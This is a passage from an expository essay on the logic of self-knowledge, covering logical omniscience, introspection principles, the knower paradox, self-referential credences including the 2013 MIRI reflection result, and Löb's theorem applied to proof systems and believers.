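In 1962, Hintikka acknowledged that someone may know p without seeing that p entails q, and proposed calling her denial of q "indefensible" instead of inconsistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics replied that the term describes a fault in the sentence, although the limitation is the person's. In the 1970s, Hintikka and Veikko Rantala tried adding worlds that contain contradictions. A reasoner who has not spotted the contradiction in such a world may consider it possible. If a logical truth is false in that world, she does not know that truth.

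Computer scientists often have a different reason to keep the standard model. *Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi) describes the model's knowledge as something a system's designer ascribes to a machine, without assuming that the machine computes it. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) argues that this external notion can satisfy all the axioms of S5, depending on what one assumes about the system. In this sense, a thermostat whose state reliably tracks the temperature knows that the room is warm, and knows that it knows. KK uses none of the thermostat's resources because the thermostat performs no introspection; only the designer can work out what information its state carries.

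### Knowledge that a reasoner has worked out

In 1984 Hector Levesque distinguished implicit belief, which includes everything that follows from what a reasoner believes, from explicit belief, which includes only what she actually holds. Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985; full version 1987) extended his logic to beliefs about beliefs and added a logic of awareness. In awareness logic, a reasoner explicitly knows φ if φ is true in every world she considers possible and she is aware of φ. The sentences she is aware of can form any set, including one that contains φ but omits an obvious consequence of φ, so she need not be logically omniscient.

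KK is much more doubtful for explicit knowledge. To know explicitly that she knows φ, a reasoner must be aware of the sentence "I know φ". If she is aware only of φ, she can know φ without knowing anything about her knowledge. Halpern and Pucella prove in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that in the basic versions of awareness logic, the impossible-worlds approach and two related approaches, the only valid principles are those of ordinary propositional logic, with each "she knows that φ" treated as an unanalysed sentence. Closure and both kinds of introspection are therefore not valid. The proof uses models in which a reasoner may consider no genuine world possible. Requiring her to consider at least one possible restores some constraints, such as not knowing two sentences that contradict each other, but it does not restore KK.

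This freedom is also a weakness, because an arbitrary awareness set can reproduce almost any pattern of knowledge without explaining it. *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness* (Lorini and Song, 2022) reduces the arbitrariness by computing awareness from a reasoner's belief base, the stock of beliefs she starts from. Halpern, Moses and Vardi define knowledge itself in terms of an algorithm that takes a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". A reasoner knows φ if her algorithm returns "Yes" to φ, and the algorithm is sound if its definite answers are correct. KK then holds if the algorithm returns "Yes" to "I know φ" whenever it returns "Yes" to φ, which depends on how the algorithm is written.

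Pucella's *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* studies the case where the algorithm searches for a deduction from what the reasoner has observed. Its main example is an eavesdropper who has intercepted a secret encrypted with one key, and that key encrypted with a second. The secret is among the data he holds, so he implicitly knows that he possesses it, but he doesn't know this explicitly because his rules let him decrypt a message only with a key he has extracted. Once he intercepts the second key, he can obtain the secret in two deductions. A logically omniscient eavesdropper would be useless for testing whether a code is secure.

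Pucella gives such a reasoner positive introspection by adding a single rule, which lets her deduce "I explicitly know t" from any sentence t. No comparable rule gives her negative introspection, because the rules that applied before she made further observations still apply afterward, so she never loses a deduction. If the eavesdropper could deduce today that he does not explicitly know the secret, he could still deduce this after he got the last key, when it would be false.

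### Checking a proof and ruling one out

The same asymmetry appears in arithmetic, where the provability predicate □ takes the place of the extra rule. Two of the so-called derivability conditions express the positive introspection of a system such as Peano arithmetic:

- Necessitation: if the system proves φ, it also proves □φ.
- Internal introspection: for every sentence φ, the system proves □φ → □□φ.

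Necessitation holds because the system can check any proof it has found. The resulting proof of □φ includes a record of the check, so it is longer than the proof of φ, but for ordinary systems its length grows only as a fixed power of the original proof's length. Positive introspection about a finished proof therefore takes little computation.

Internal introspection covers even proofs that nobody has found. Necessitation applies case by case, since the record of checking a particular proof of φ can be turned into a proof of □φ. For internal introspection, the system has to prove that this can be done for any proof of φ. Peano arithmetic can prove this by using induction to cover checks of any length. It therefore proves □φ → □□φ even when φ has no proof. The proof of Löb's theorem uses both conditions, together with the distribution axiom for □.

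Negative introspection would require the reasoner to recognise every sentence she will never prove. Suppose that some program, the announcer, eventually prints "no proof" for each sentence that Peano arithmetic does not prove, and never prints it for a sentence that Peano arithmetic does prove. A contradiction follows:

1. Take any sentence φ. Run the announcer and an exhaustive search for proofs side by side, a step of each in turn.
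2. If φ has a proof, the search finds it. If φ has none, the announcer prints "no proof". One of these happens after a finite time, so the combined procedure decides whether any given sentence is provable.
3. Let φ be the sentence "program p halts on input x". If p does halt, Peano arithmetic proves φ by writing out the run. If p does not halt, φ is false, and Peano arithmetic does not prove it, assuming that it proves no false sentences of this kind. So the combined procedure also decides whether any given program halts.
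4. Build a program D that takes the code of a program and uses the combined procedure to find out whether that program halts on its own code. If the answer is yes, D loops forever. If the answer is no, D stops.
5. Run D on its own code. It halts exactly if the procedure finds that it does not halt. The procedure is therefore wrong about D, so the announcer cannot exist.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, and steps 4 and 5 outline his argument. The assumption in step 3 is mild, and a longer argument requires only that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

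The argument does not depend on how the announcer works. An announcer that used stronger axioms than the proof search, or rules of thumb that happen to be right, would still fail on some sentence, though it could succeed on many others. For instance, standard set theory proves that Peano arithmetic never proves 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic itself, if consistent, cannot prove any sentence of the form ¬□φ. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that some sentence has no proof would also prove the system consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this sort cannot prove its own consistency.

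The π program can, however, find out whether it has proved φ so far by reading today's list to the end. Similarly, if a knowledge algorithm always stops within a set time, its owner can run it on φ and see whether it returns "Yes". If it doesn't, she may still want to know whether it refuted φ ("No") or gave up ("?"), because the difference matters in deciding whether to keep working on the problem. Halpern and Pucella note in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* that their logic treats both answers as a lack of knowledge.

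Weak reasoners can even have complete knowledge of their own ignorance. The eavesdropper's rules are so simple that a program can quickly decide whether they lead from a given set of messages to a given secret. He could use such a program to establish that he cannot read the message as of a particular time. The undecidability argument does not apply to him because his rules cannot express facts about arbitrary computations.

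Pucella's logic does include one unrestricted form of negative introspection, which says that if the reasoner does not explicitly know φ, she implicitly knows that she does not. This principle holds because two situations are indistinguishable to her only if she has made the same observations in both, and the same observations support the same deductions. It holds even if her rules are those of Peano arithmetic. She would then implicitly know, of each unprovable sentence, that she cannot deduce it, although no program could list those sentences. Such implicit knowledge is information contained in her situation, and does not give her a method for answering questions.

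Credences can partly substitute for a proof that a search will never halt. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor, a program whose credences no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit. They prove that if an efficient program generates a sequence of computations that never halt, the inductor's credence that the nth of them halts within f(n) steps tends to 0, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. The inductor therefore learns not to expect searches for proofs of unprovable sentences to succeed within such bounds. But if its axioms do not settle whether a given search halts, its credence that the search eventually succeeds never falls to 0.

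### Predicting an answer and remembering one

A reasoner might also want to know what she is about to conclude. Suppose a forecaster takes the code of any program and a yes-or-no question, and predicts the program's answer. A contrarian program can obtain its own code by the method of the diagonal lemma, run the forecaster on that code and the question it was asked, and return the opposite of the prediction. If the forecaster finishes, its prediction is wrong. If it never finishes, it makes no prediction and the contrarian program never answers.

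The contrarian program takes only slightly longer to run than the forecaster it calls, so a slower forecaster can predict it by running it to the end. But someone can build another contrarian program around the slower forecaster, and the slower forecaster will fail to predict that program. So every forecaster fails on some program, although for each program that gives an answer, some forecaster predicts it correctly.

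Few reasoners set out to refute their own predictions. This argument does not stop a reasoner from predicting herself if she ignores the forecast or tends to go along with it, but she still needs a method that is faster than doing the computation she is predicting. If the π program could correctly predict that its long computation will return a 7, it would already have the digit. Without a shortcut, it can do no better than assign a credence of 0.1 to answering 7. That is a reasonable belief about its own future, but it contains no more information than the program's belief about π.

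A program can avoid these difficulties when remembering its answers by recording each one as it gives it and reading the record later. Even the contrarian program can do this without error, because the answer is settled before it is recorded and the record has no influence on it. Prediction fails when the forecast influences the answer it is about. A proof the system has completed is already settled, like a recorded answer, which is why contrarian programs pose no problem for necessitation.

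### The price of another "I know that"

The program can have explicit knowledge of one level, but not of every level. If KK requires a separate entry on the program's list for each thing it knows, a single theorem needs infinitely many entries. The list is finite on any given day, so it violates KK unless it is empty. This does not contradict internal introspection, since □φ means only that a proof exists, not that the program has already found it. If the program applied Pucella's rule to each new entry as soon as it appeared, it would also never get past its first theorem. Pucella allows a designer to restrict the rule to certain sentences. Applying it only to sentences that do not mention knowledge would give the program one level of self-knowledge and let it go on to prove other theorems.

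The number of levels worth having depends on what the reasoner could do with them, and working out that number also takes time. Suppose someone offers the π program $10 for a correct digit. A guess is worth $1 on average, so thinking can add at most $9. Before deciding whether to compute the digit, the program could estimate how long the computation would take, and before that it could consider whether the estimate is worth making. If each layer of deliberation costs at least one cent, at most 900 layers could be worth their cost. But this is only an upper limit, and calculating the best stopping point would add another layer.

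Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), treated each step of computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the reasoner's eventual choice, minus the loss from delay. Calculating this value exactly could take longer than solving the original problem, so they estimated it using simplifying assumptions, such as that the reasoner will act immediately after the next step. They applied the method in game-playing programs to choose which lines of play to examine. The regress of reasoning about reasoning stops because the program's designer has fixed the estimation method and the program does not evaluate it.

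In *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991), Barton Lipman asked whether the full regress makes sense and gave conditions under which a single decision problem can represent the whole infinite hierarchy, including the choice of how to solve that problem. His result helps a theorist describe a limited reasoner without cutting off the hierarchy at an arbitrary level, but it does not give the reasoner a way to work through the hierarchy with little computation. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their logical inductor uses its resources inefficiently and does not "think about what to think about".

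### Being ready to answer

A natural way to avoid the storage problem is to say that a reasoner knows that she knows φ if she would answer correctly when asked. This is a computational version of being "in a position to know". Halpern, Moses and Vardi's definition already works this way, since it concerns what the algorithm would return. This approach also offers a reply to the worry that a reasoner with only implicit self-knowledge makes no identifiable mistake, because a reasoner who would answer correctly already has the self-knowledge that the requirement demands.

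The proposal works well for theorems with recorded proofs. To answer "Do you know that you know that you know φ?", the program can remove the phrases about knowledge and check whether φ is on its list. This short rule replaces infinitely many entries, and it is correct if having a proof of a theorem is enough to know it. The rule may fail for what the program learns through an inexact camera, because of margins for error.

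The proposal needs a time limit. Without one, the π program counts as already knowing the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, because it would eventually give the right answer, and as logically omniscient about everything its axioms can settle. But a fixed limit of, say, one second makes KK fail. Each extra "you know that" takes a little time to read, so at some point the program can answer one question in time but not the next. A limit that grows with the length of the question allows KK to hold at every level, while keeping remote digits of π beyond the program's present knowledge.

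Asking a reasoner what it believes can also change what it believes. A mathematician who has never considered φ may find a quick proof when someone asks whether she believes it, and answer "yes", although a moment earlier the true answer was "no". A program can avoid this by checking its record before it starts to think. The proposal saves memory but takes more time, because a disposition does nothing until someone asks. If the program needs a fact about its own knowledge to plan its work, it must ask itself, and choosing which questions to ask brings back the problem of how much to think.

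It cannot provide full negative introspection, because a program disposed to answer "Will you ever prove φ?" correctly for every φ would be the same as the announcer.

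## Why exact self-knowledge leads to paradox

A program that reads its own list of beliefs without error can know exactly what it believes about π. But sentences about the program's own beliefs cause a problem that better memory cannot fix, because their truth can depend on whether the program believes them. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the best-known case in 1960 and called it the paradox of the knower. Grim, in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, describes it as a purified form of the surprise examination. In a one-day version, the teacher announces that there will be an exam tomorrow and that the pupils do not know this. Removing the exam from the announcement leaves only the claim that the reasoner does not know this very claim.

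Let K(⌜φ⌝) be a formula of arithmetic, perhaps with some added vocabulary, that means "the reasoner knows the sentence numbered ⌜φ⌝". The diagonal lemma, applied to "the reasoner does not know the sentence numbered x", supplies a sentence D for which

D ↔ ¬K(⌜D⌝)

is a theorem. Two principles of epistemic logic then produce a contradiction: truth (the reasoner knows only truths) and necessitation (she knows every theorem).

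1. Suppose the reasoner knows D.
2. Then D is true (truth).
3. D is equivalent to the claim that she does not know D, so she does not know it. This contradicts line 1.
4. So she does not know D. The supposition in line 1 has done its work, and line 4 is a theorem.
5. By the equivalence, D is a theorem too.
6. So she knows D (necessitation), which contradicts line 4.

Kaplan and Montague originally assumed slightly less. Instead of necessitation, they required only that the reasoner knows one instance of the truth principle and knows what follows from it. For D, that instance is "if I know D, then D". Together with the equivalence, it implies D, so she knows D, which again leads to a contradiction.

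Montague's 1963 theorem applies to any formula N(x) with one free variable, whether or not it expresses knowledge, in a theory with enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma. The theory is inconsistent if, for every sentence φ, including those that contain N, it proves N(⌜φ⌝) → φ, and proves N(⌜φ⌝) whenever it proves φ. Montague was arguing against treating necessity as a predicate of sentences, but the theorem applies to any predicate with these two properties. *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* points out that these results generalise Tarski's theorem that a consistent language of this kind cannot contain its own truth predicate.

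The theorem assumes neither KK nor negative introspection, and it does not use distribution, so someone who rejects KK for Williamson's reasons still has to deal with the knower paradox. The paradox depends on a general kind of self-knowledge. The truth principle is a theorem, so by necessitation the reasoner knows, of each sentence, that if she knows it, it is true.

If K means "the system can prove" (written □), K satisfies necessitation and D is Gödel's sentence G. No contradiction follows, because a consistent system does not prove □G → G, and Löb's theorem extends this limit to every sentence the system cannot prove. The truth principle is harder to give up for knowledge, since knowing something false seems impossible by definition. The usual alternative is to restrict necessitation. In 1983, C. Anthony Anderson proposed a hierarchy of knowledge predicates, modelled on Tarski's hierarchy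 of truth predicates. The reasoner then lacks first-level knowledge of D, but she can prove this and know it at the second level. A sentence about second-level knowledge needs a third level, and so on, so no level covers everything she knows.

### Attaching "knows" to sentences instead of numbers

In epistemic logic, K is an operator, which attaches directly to a sentence to make a longer sentence, as "not" does. A predicate attaches to the name of a thing, which here is the number of a sentence. Treating K as an operator blocks the derivation at its first step, because the diagonal lemma needs a formula such as ¬K(x), in which x stands for a number, and "K x" is then as ungrammatical as "it is not the case that seven".

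The operator language has no other way to produce D either, because S5 does not prove D ↔ ¬KD for any formula D. All the axioms of S5 hold in a model with a single world that is accessible from itself, and its rules of inference preserve truth there. In that model Kφ has the same truth value as φ, so D ↔ ¬KD has the same truth value as D ↔ ¬D, which is false whichever formula D is.

Treating credence as an operator avoids the paradox but limits what we can express. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, gives the example "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief." This means Annie is certain that there is some sentence in which Billy's credence is above 0 and below 1. With an operator, we can express this about any particular sentence, but we have no variable that ranges over all sentences. We also can't express "some of my beliefs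 are false" or "everything I know is true", which are natural things for a reasoner to say about herself. A hierarchy of languages has a similar defect, because each language can describe only the credences of those below it. If we add a predicate for credence to arithmetic, we can quantify over sentences, but the diagonal lemma then applies to that predicate.

Self-reference can also arise by accident. In another of Campbell-Moore's examples, a candidate named Smith announces that he has no high credence in anything the future Prime Minister says today. Smith will win, but he does not know this. His remark is grammatical and would be harmless if he lost, so a rule of grammar that excluded it would have to depend on the election result. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) makes a related criticism of Hintikka's logic, which Hintikka meant for human-like reasoners. Such reasoners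 can say "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2", so the logic ought to handle such sentences soundly.

Many logicians nevertheless concluded from Montague's theorem that knowledge and necessity must be operators. Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, argues that switching to operators is not enough to escape the paradox. The problem could return if the operator language also has a truth predicate. "The reasoner knows that the sentence numbered x is true" is then a formula with an open place for a number, so the diagonal lemma applies to it. Whether a contradiction follows depends on the rules for truth. The operator language is safe because it can express so little, so each addition that lets it describe the reasoner more fully requires a new check for consistency.

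### A sentence about one's own credence

A reasoner with credences still faces the paradox if her self-knowledge is exact. This is so even without the truth principle, which credences need not satisfy because a credence can be high in a falsehood. Let χ be a sentence provably equivalent to "my credence in χ is below 1/2", and let c be the reasoner's credence in χ. Assume that she gives equal credence to provably equivalent sentences. Assume also that she is certain of her exact credences, so that she gives credence 1 to true statements about them and 0 to false ones.

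- If c is below 1/2, she is certain that it is. She is then certain of χ, so c is 1.
- If c is 1/2 or more, she is certain that it is not below 1/2. She is then certain that χ is false, so c is 0.

A credence of 0.3 would have to be 1, and credences of 0.5 and 0.8 would both have to be 0. The same reasoning rules out every other value from 0 to 1. Campbell-Moore reports that Michael Caie used this argument in 2013 as a prima facie case against the requirement that credences obey the laws of probability. The argument could equally well count against the requirement of exact self-knowledge.

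The problem arises even for ordinary sentences like "I will pass." Suppose a student studies only when she doubts herself, and will pass an exam if and only if her credence that she will pass is below 1/2. Even an operator language can describe her situation. If she obeys the laws of probability and knows her credences exactly, the argument above implies that she cannot be certain that her passing depends on her credence in this way, however good her evidence. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, likewise traces the puzzle to cases where a credence can be evidence for the proposition it concerns.

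The argument about χ uses certainty on both sides of the threshold. In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) prove that positive introspection alone leads to paradox if it is an axiom. "Typefree" means that the credences also cover sentences about those same credences. Their theory gives credence 1 to each of its own theorems (necessitation for certainty) and leaves out the truth principle, since being certain of something does not make it true. They then add positive introspection, the axiom that if the reasoner is certain of φ, she is certain that she is certain of φ. Let λ be equivalent to "I am not certain of λ".

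1. The reasoner is certain that if she is certain of λ, then λ is false (the equivalence and necessitation).
2. So if she is certain that she is certain of λ, she is certain that λ is false.
3. If she is certain of λ, she is certain that she is certain of it (positive introspection).
4. So if she is certain of λ, she is also certain that λ is false. Her credences in λ and its negation add up to 1, so she is not certain of λ.
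5. Line 4 proves λ, so she is certain of λ (necessitation), which is a contradiction.

The last line applies necessitation to a step that depends on the introspection axiom, so the proof requires her to be certain of that axiom. As Cieśliński and colleagues note, the proof does not rule out that positive introspection could be true of a reasoner who is not certain of it as a general principle. They also prove that adding either negative introspection for certainty or its converse makes the theory inconsistent. The theory can consistently include the converse of positive introspection, which says that if she is certain that she is certain of φ, then she is certain of φ. They also show that although the theory gives credence 1 to everything it proves, no consistent extension of it can prove the general statement that it does so.

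### Certainty about every interval

A reasoner could escape the contradiction about χ by knowing little about herself. For example, she could have a credence of 0.8 in χ, and so a credence of 0.8 that her credence in χ is below 1/2. She would be consistent but badly wrong about her own mind. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to give up much less self-knowledge. Their result came out of a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied how a program could reason about its own reasoning. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented it as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. A language cannot contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a symbol for credences in its own sentences, and a reasoner's credences about her own credences can then be almost exactly right.

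Their requirement is a schema with one instance for every sentence φ of the language and every pair of rational numbers a and b:

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Longrightarrow\; P\big(a < \mathsf{P}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b\big) = 1$$

Here $P$ is the reasoner's actual credence, and $\mathsf{P}$ is the symbol she uses to talk about it. If her credence in rain is 0.7, she is certain that it lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.69999 and 0.70001. The schema never requires her to be certain that it is exactly 0.7. *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth*, a guide to the 2013 paper, derives a kind of converse. If she gives any credence above 0 to the claim that her credence in φ is at least a and at most b, then her credence in φ is in that range. Otherwise some open interval would contain her credence and exclude the whole range. She would be certain that her credence lay in that interval,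 so she would give the claim credence 0.

Under the schema, her credence c in χ must be exactly 1/2. If c were below 1/2, it would lie in the interval from −1 to 1/2, so she would be certain that c is below 1/2, and c would have to be 1. If c were above 1/2, she would be certain of that, and c would have to be 0. No open interval that ends at 1/2 contains 1/2, so when c is 1/2 the schema does not require her to be certain that c is below 1/2 or that it is above. She is certain that c is between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but gives credence 1/2 to its being below 1/2. In the same way, a sentence equivalent to "my credence in this sentence is below 0.3" gets a credence of exactly 0.3.

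She is still slightly wrong about herself. Her credence in χ is 1/2, which is not below 1/2, so χ is false. An onlooker who could see her credence would reject χ. The reasoner cannot do the same, because rejecting χ would lower her credence below 1/2 and make χ true.

### Why such credences exist

The schema covers every sentence at once, including sentences about credences in sentences about credences, so it is not obvious that any assignment satisfies all of it. The case of χ illustrates the idea with a graph of the credence that exact self-knowledge would require against the reasoner's actual credence. The required credence is 1 when the actual credence is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. A solution is a point where the two are equal, but the graph jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/2 without passing through such a point. The schema allows any value from 0 to 1 when the actual credence is exactly 1/2.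 This fills the jump with a vertical segment, and at its midpoint both credences are 1/2.

The general proof does the same for all sentences together:

1. An assignment of credences is coherent if it comes from spreading a total weight of 1 over models, which are complete interpretations of the language, so that the credence in φ is the weight of the models in which φ is true. Let A be the set of coherent assignments that give credence 1 to the chosen axioms. A mixture of two members of A is again in A, and A is compact, which roughly means that it is closed and bounded enough for limits to stay inside it.
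2. For each assignment Q in A, list every true statement about Q of the form "the credence in φ is between a and b".
3. Let f(Q) be the set of assignments in A that are certain of everything on Q's list. It is never empty. One can take a model of the axioms, interpret the credence symbol as Q, and put all the weight on that model. Mixtures of members of f(Q) also belong to f(Q).
4. Suppose some assignments approach Q, and each has a partner that is certain of its list. If the partners approach a limit, the limit is certain of Q's list. This works because any open interval that contains Q's credence in φ also contains the credences of all assignments close enough to Q. It would fail for exact values.
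5. A fixed-point theorem due to Shizuo Kakutani says that under these conditions some assignment P belongs to f(P). P is then certain of every true interval statement about itself.

The proof gives no method for finding P, and no program could compute it if the axioms include Peano arithmetic. A program that could compute P to any accuracy could go through all sentences in order, adding each one or its negation to a theory. At least one of the two always keeps at least half of the remaining weight, so the program could find one that keeps more than a third. The resulting theory would contain Peano arithmetic and be complete and consistent, and a program could decide its theorems. J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 strengthening of Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no such theory exists.

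### What certainty about intervals leaves out

The reasoner satisfies every instance of the schema but cannot be certain that she does. Suppose she were certain that every instance holds and that her credences are coherent. She could then repeat the argument about χ and conclude that her credence in χ is exactly 1/2, and therefore not below 1/2, which makes χ false. Her credence in χ would then be 0, though the schema requires it to be 1/2. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a stronger result, that she cannot give any credence above 0 to her own coherence together with an internal version of the schema. With suitable choices of the quantities involved, a reasoner can satisfy a weaker condition, stated in terms of expectations, and be certain that she does.

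A stranger problem arises with a sentence G that is equivalent to "my credence in G is below 1". By the argument already used for χ, her credence in G is exactly 1. She is therefore certain that her credence in G is below 1, which is false. She is also certain that it is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. So she is certain that her credence is at most 1 − 1/n for some positive whole number n, yet for each particular n she is certain that it is above 1 − 1/n.

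No ordinary whole number fits this description, but a number in a nonstandard model of arithmetic can. Such models obey the axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that any credences satisfying the schema give a total weight of 0 to models with only the ordinary numbers. According to the same post, all the weight can go to models with only the ordinary numbers if the weights need to add up correctly only for finitely many sets of models at a time. That changes how one interprets the credences but not the credences themselves, so the reasoner is still certain that such a number exists and certain that it is not 1, not 2, not 3 and so on.

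### Leaving some credences undefined

Campbell-Moore avoids this result by giving up the assumption that every sentence has a single credence. The method adapts Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which assigns truth values in stages and leaves some sentences without one. It starts from possible worlds, each with weights that represent what the reasoner would believe there.

In Campbell-Moore's example, an urn holds 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the reasoner only whether it is yellow. Suppose it is blue. The evaluation starts with facts about colours, so "the ball is blue" is true in the blue world and false in the others. At the next stage, "my credence that the ball is blue is 1/2" is true in the blue and red worlds, the only ones she considers possible. A stage later, it is true that she is certain of that credence, so her self-knowledge here is exact.

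A sentence that has no truth value in some worlds can have a range of credences. If three worlds have equal weight and φ is true in one, false in another and undecided in the third, the credence in φ runs from 1/3 to 2/3. For a reasoner who is certain of her own weights, χ has no truth value in any world she considers possible, because its value depends on how much weight falls on worlds where χ is true, which in turn depends on χ. Her credence in χ therefore runs from 0 to 1, so it is neither true that her credence is at least 1/2 nor true that it is below 1/2.

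Campbell-Moore then uses a truth predicate to state introspection. If it is true that the reasoner's credence in φ is at least α, then she is certain that it is. Likewise, if it is true that her credence is not at least α, then she is certain that it is not. Both principles hold without contradiction, so the reasoner has both positive and negative introspection. Without the truth predicate, positive introspection still holds, but negative introspection fails for sentences like χ, because her credence in χ is not at least 1/2 and she is not certain of this.

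The version with the truth predicate avoids the paradox because it does not apply to χ. The sentence "My credence in χ is not at least 1/2" has no value under the staged evaluation, so the predicate does not count it as true and the principle requires nothing. Campbell-Moore, following Johannes Stern, defends this version by arguing that a truth predicate is the proper device for moving between a sentence and its name. That explains why the principle should take this form, but it gives the reasoner no more information about her attitude to χ.

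Under the 2013 schema, she has a definite credence in χ, knows it to a million decimal places, and can use it to price a bet on χ. A range from 0 to 1 gives her no basis for pricing the bet, and "χ or not χ" gets the same range even though it is a logical truth. Campbell-Moore's account does better for sentences whose evaluation rests on ordinary facts, because the reasoner can know their exact values. If the weights over worlds behave normally, the account also prevents her from being certain that some number has a property while being certain that each of 1, 2, 3 and so on lacks it.

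The choice between the two depends partly on whether a rational person should have a credence in χ at all. Bowen argues that she should suspend judgment about such sentences, which fits an undefined credence better than a credence of exactly 1/2. But the student who passes only if she doubts herself may have to decide whether to pay in advance for a resit, and she needs something more definite than suspended judgment to make that decision.

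The two accounts differ less in computability. In Campbell-Moore's worlds, the arithmetical vocabulary always has its standard meaning, so the reasoner is certain of every truth of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that when credences keep that standard meaning and cover the whole language, no formula of arithmetic can define them. Such a formula would pick out the arithmetical truths, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. Any computable credences can be defined by a formula of arithmetic, so these credences are not computable. The 2013 credences are not computable either, and they assign 1 to every theorem. On both accounts, the reasoner's credence that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7 is already 0 or 1. The π program, which sensibly assigns this 0.1, needs self-knowledge that improves as it computes. The logical inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues has this kind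 of self-knowledge, since the errors in its estimates of its own credences shrink towards 0 as it computes, and its credences in sentences like χ approach the threshold.

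## Why a proof system cannot vouch for its own proofs

In the 1920s, David Hilbert wanted to use mathematics to justify its own methods, because some mathematicians doubted that reasoning about infinite sets was safe. He planned to write mathematics as a formal system, in which every proof is a finite string of symbols, and then to show by elementary reasoning about strings that no proof ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. This reasoning had to be finitary, meaning that a general claim about numbers asserts something only when someone supplies a particular numeral. If this reasoning could prove the system consistent, mathematicians could use infinite sets without first believing in them.

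If a consistent system includes ordinary arithmetic, every calculation result it proves is correct. Suppose the π program adopts some doubtful extra axioms and uses them to prove that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is a 7. If the digit is really a 4, a long computation proves this from the ordinary axioms, so the enlarged system proves both and is inconsistent. The same reasoning applies to any claim that all numbers pass some mechanical check, because a computation would reveal an exception. But a consistent system can still prove some false sentences, such as that a program halts when it actually runs forever.

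Full trust requires the soundness schema, □φ → φ for every φ, meaning that if the system can prove φ, then φ holds. Weaver (2013) observes in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* that consistency is effectively a special case. When φ is 0 = 1, which the system refutes, the schema amounts to the statement that the system cannot prove 0 = 1.

### Löb's theorem

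Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability. Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H equivalent to its own provability is provable. Martin Löb answered in 1955 that it is, by proving more generally that if a system proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ. The theorem applies to H because the system proves □H → H as half of the equivalence.

The proof needs the diagonal lemma, distribution, and the two derivability conditions that express positive introspection. Every line below is a theorem of the system.

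1. □φ → φ (the assumption).
2. L ↔ (□L → φ), for some sentence L (diagonal lemma).
3. □L → □(□L → φ) (necessitation and distribution, from line 2).
4. □L → (□□L → □φ) (distribution, from line 3).
5. □L → □□L (internal introspection).
6. □L → □φ (lines 4 and 5).
7. □L → φ (lines 6 and 1).
8. L (lines 7 and 2).
9. □L (necessitation, from line 8).
10. φ (lines 7 and 9).

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is 0 = 1. If the system proves its own consistency, it proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency.

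A consistent system can therefore prove "if this system proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ. Those instances give no assurance that the system's proofs are reliable, because the conditional follows from φ alone.

This limit applies even to statements about the digits of π. Suppose again that the digit is a 4. If Peano arithmetic proved "if Peano arithmetic proves that the digit is a 7, then it is a 7", it would prove that the digit is a 7, and it would be inconsistent. The same holds for every digit except 4. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, all ten statements of this form are true, but the π program can never prove them all. It can prove that they follow from the consistency of Peano arithmetic, but it cannot prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

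A system cannot, in general, recover self-trust by weakening its self-knowledge, even though line 5 uses self-knowledge to rule out self-trust. Robert Jeroslow found in 1971 that a slightly modified consistency statement remains unprovable even without internal introspection, as Grobner (2026) notes in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*.

### From proofs to beliefs

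The ten-line argument does not require □ to mean provability. Smullyan (1986), in *Logicians who reason about themselves*, applied it to belief, using puzzles about an island where knights make only true statements and knaves only false ones. In a puzzle of this kind, a doctor has convinced a patient that a cure will work if she believes it will. An islander then tells her, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, the cure will work."

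The patient supposes that she comes to believe he is a knight. She would then believe what he said, and by positive introspection she would believe that she believes he is a knight. From these two beliefs she would conclude that the cure will work, and so, according to the doctor, it would work. She has now shown that if she ever believes he is a knight, the cure will work. This is what he said, so he is a knight. Now that she believes this, she also believes that the cure will work.

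The islander's remark corresponds to L, and the doctor's advice corresponds to line 1. The patient's conclusion is fine if the doctor is right. But a reasoner who trusts all her beliefs accepts "if I believe φ, then φ" for every φ, even without a doctor's advice, so a suitable remark could bring her to believe anything. Smullyan called a reasoner modest if she accepts such conditionals only for things she already believes. By Löb's theorem, a consistent reasoner who meets the conditions of the proof must be modest.

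KD45 reasoners are not modest, since complete introspection makes them accept every such conditional. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, by Seth Ahrenbach, works out what happens when the standard logics of knowledge and belief gain a sentence like L for every φ. All of them become inconsistent:

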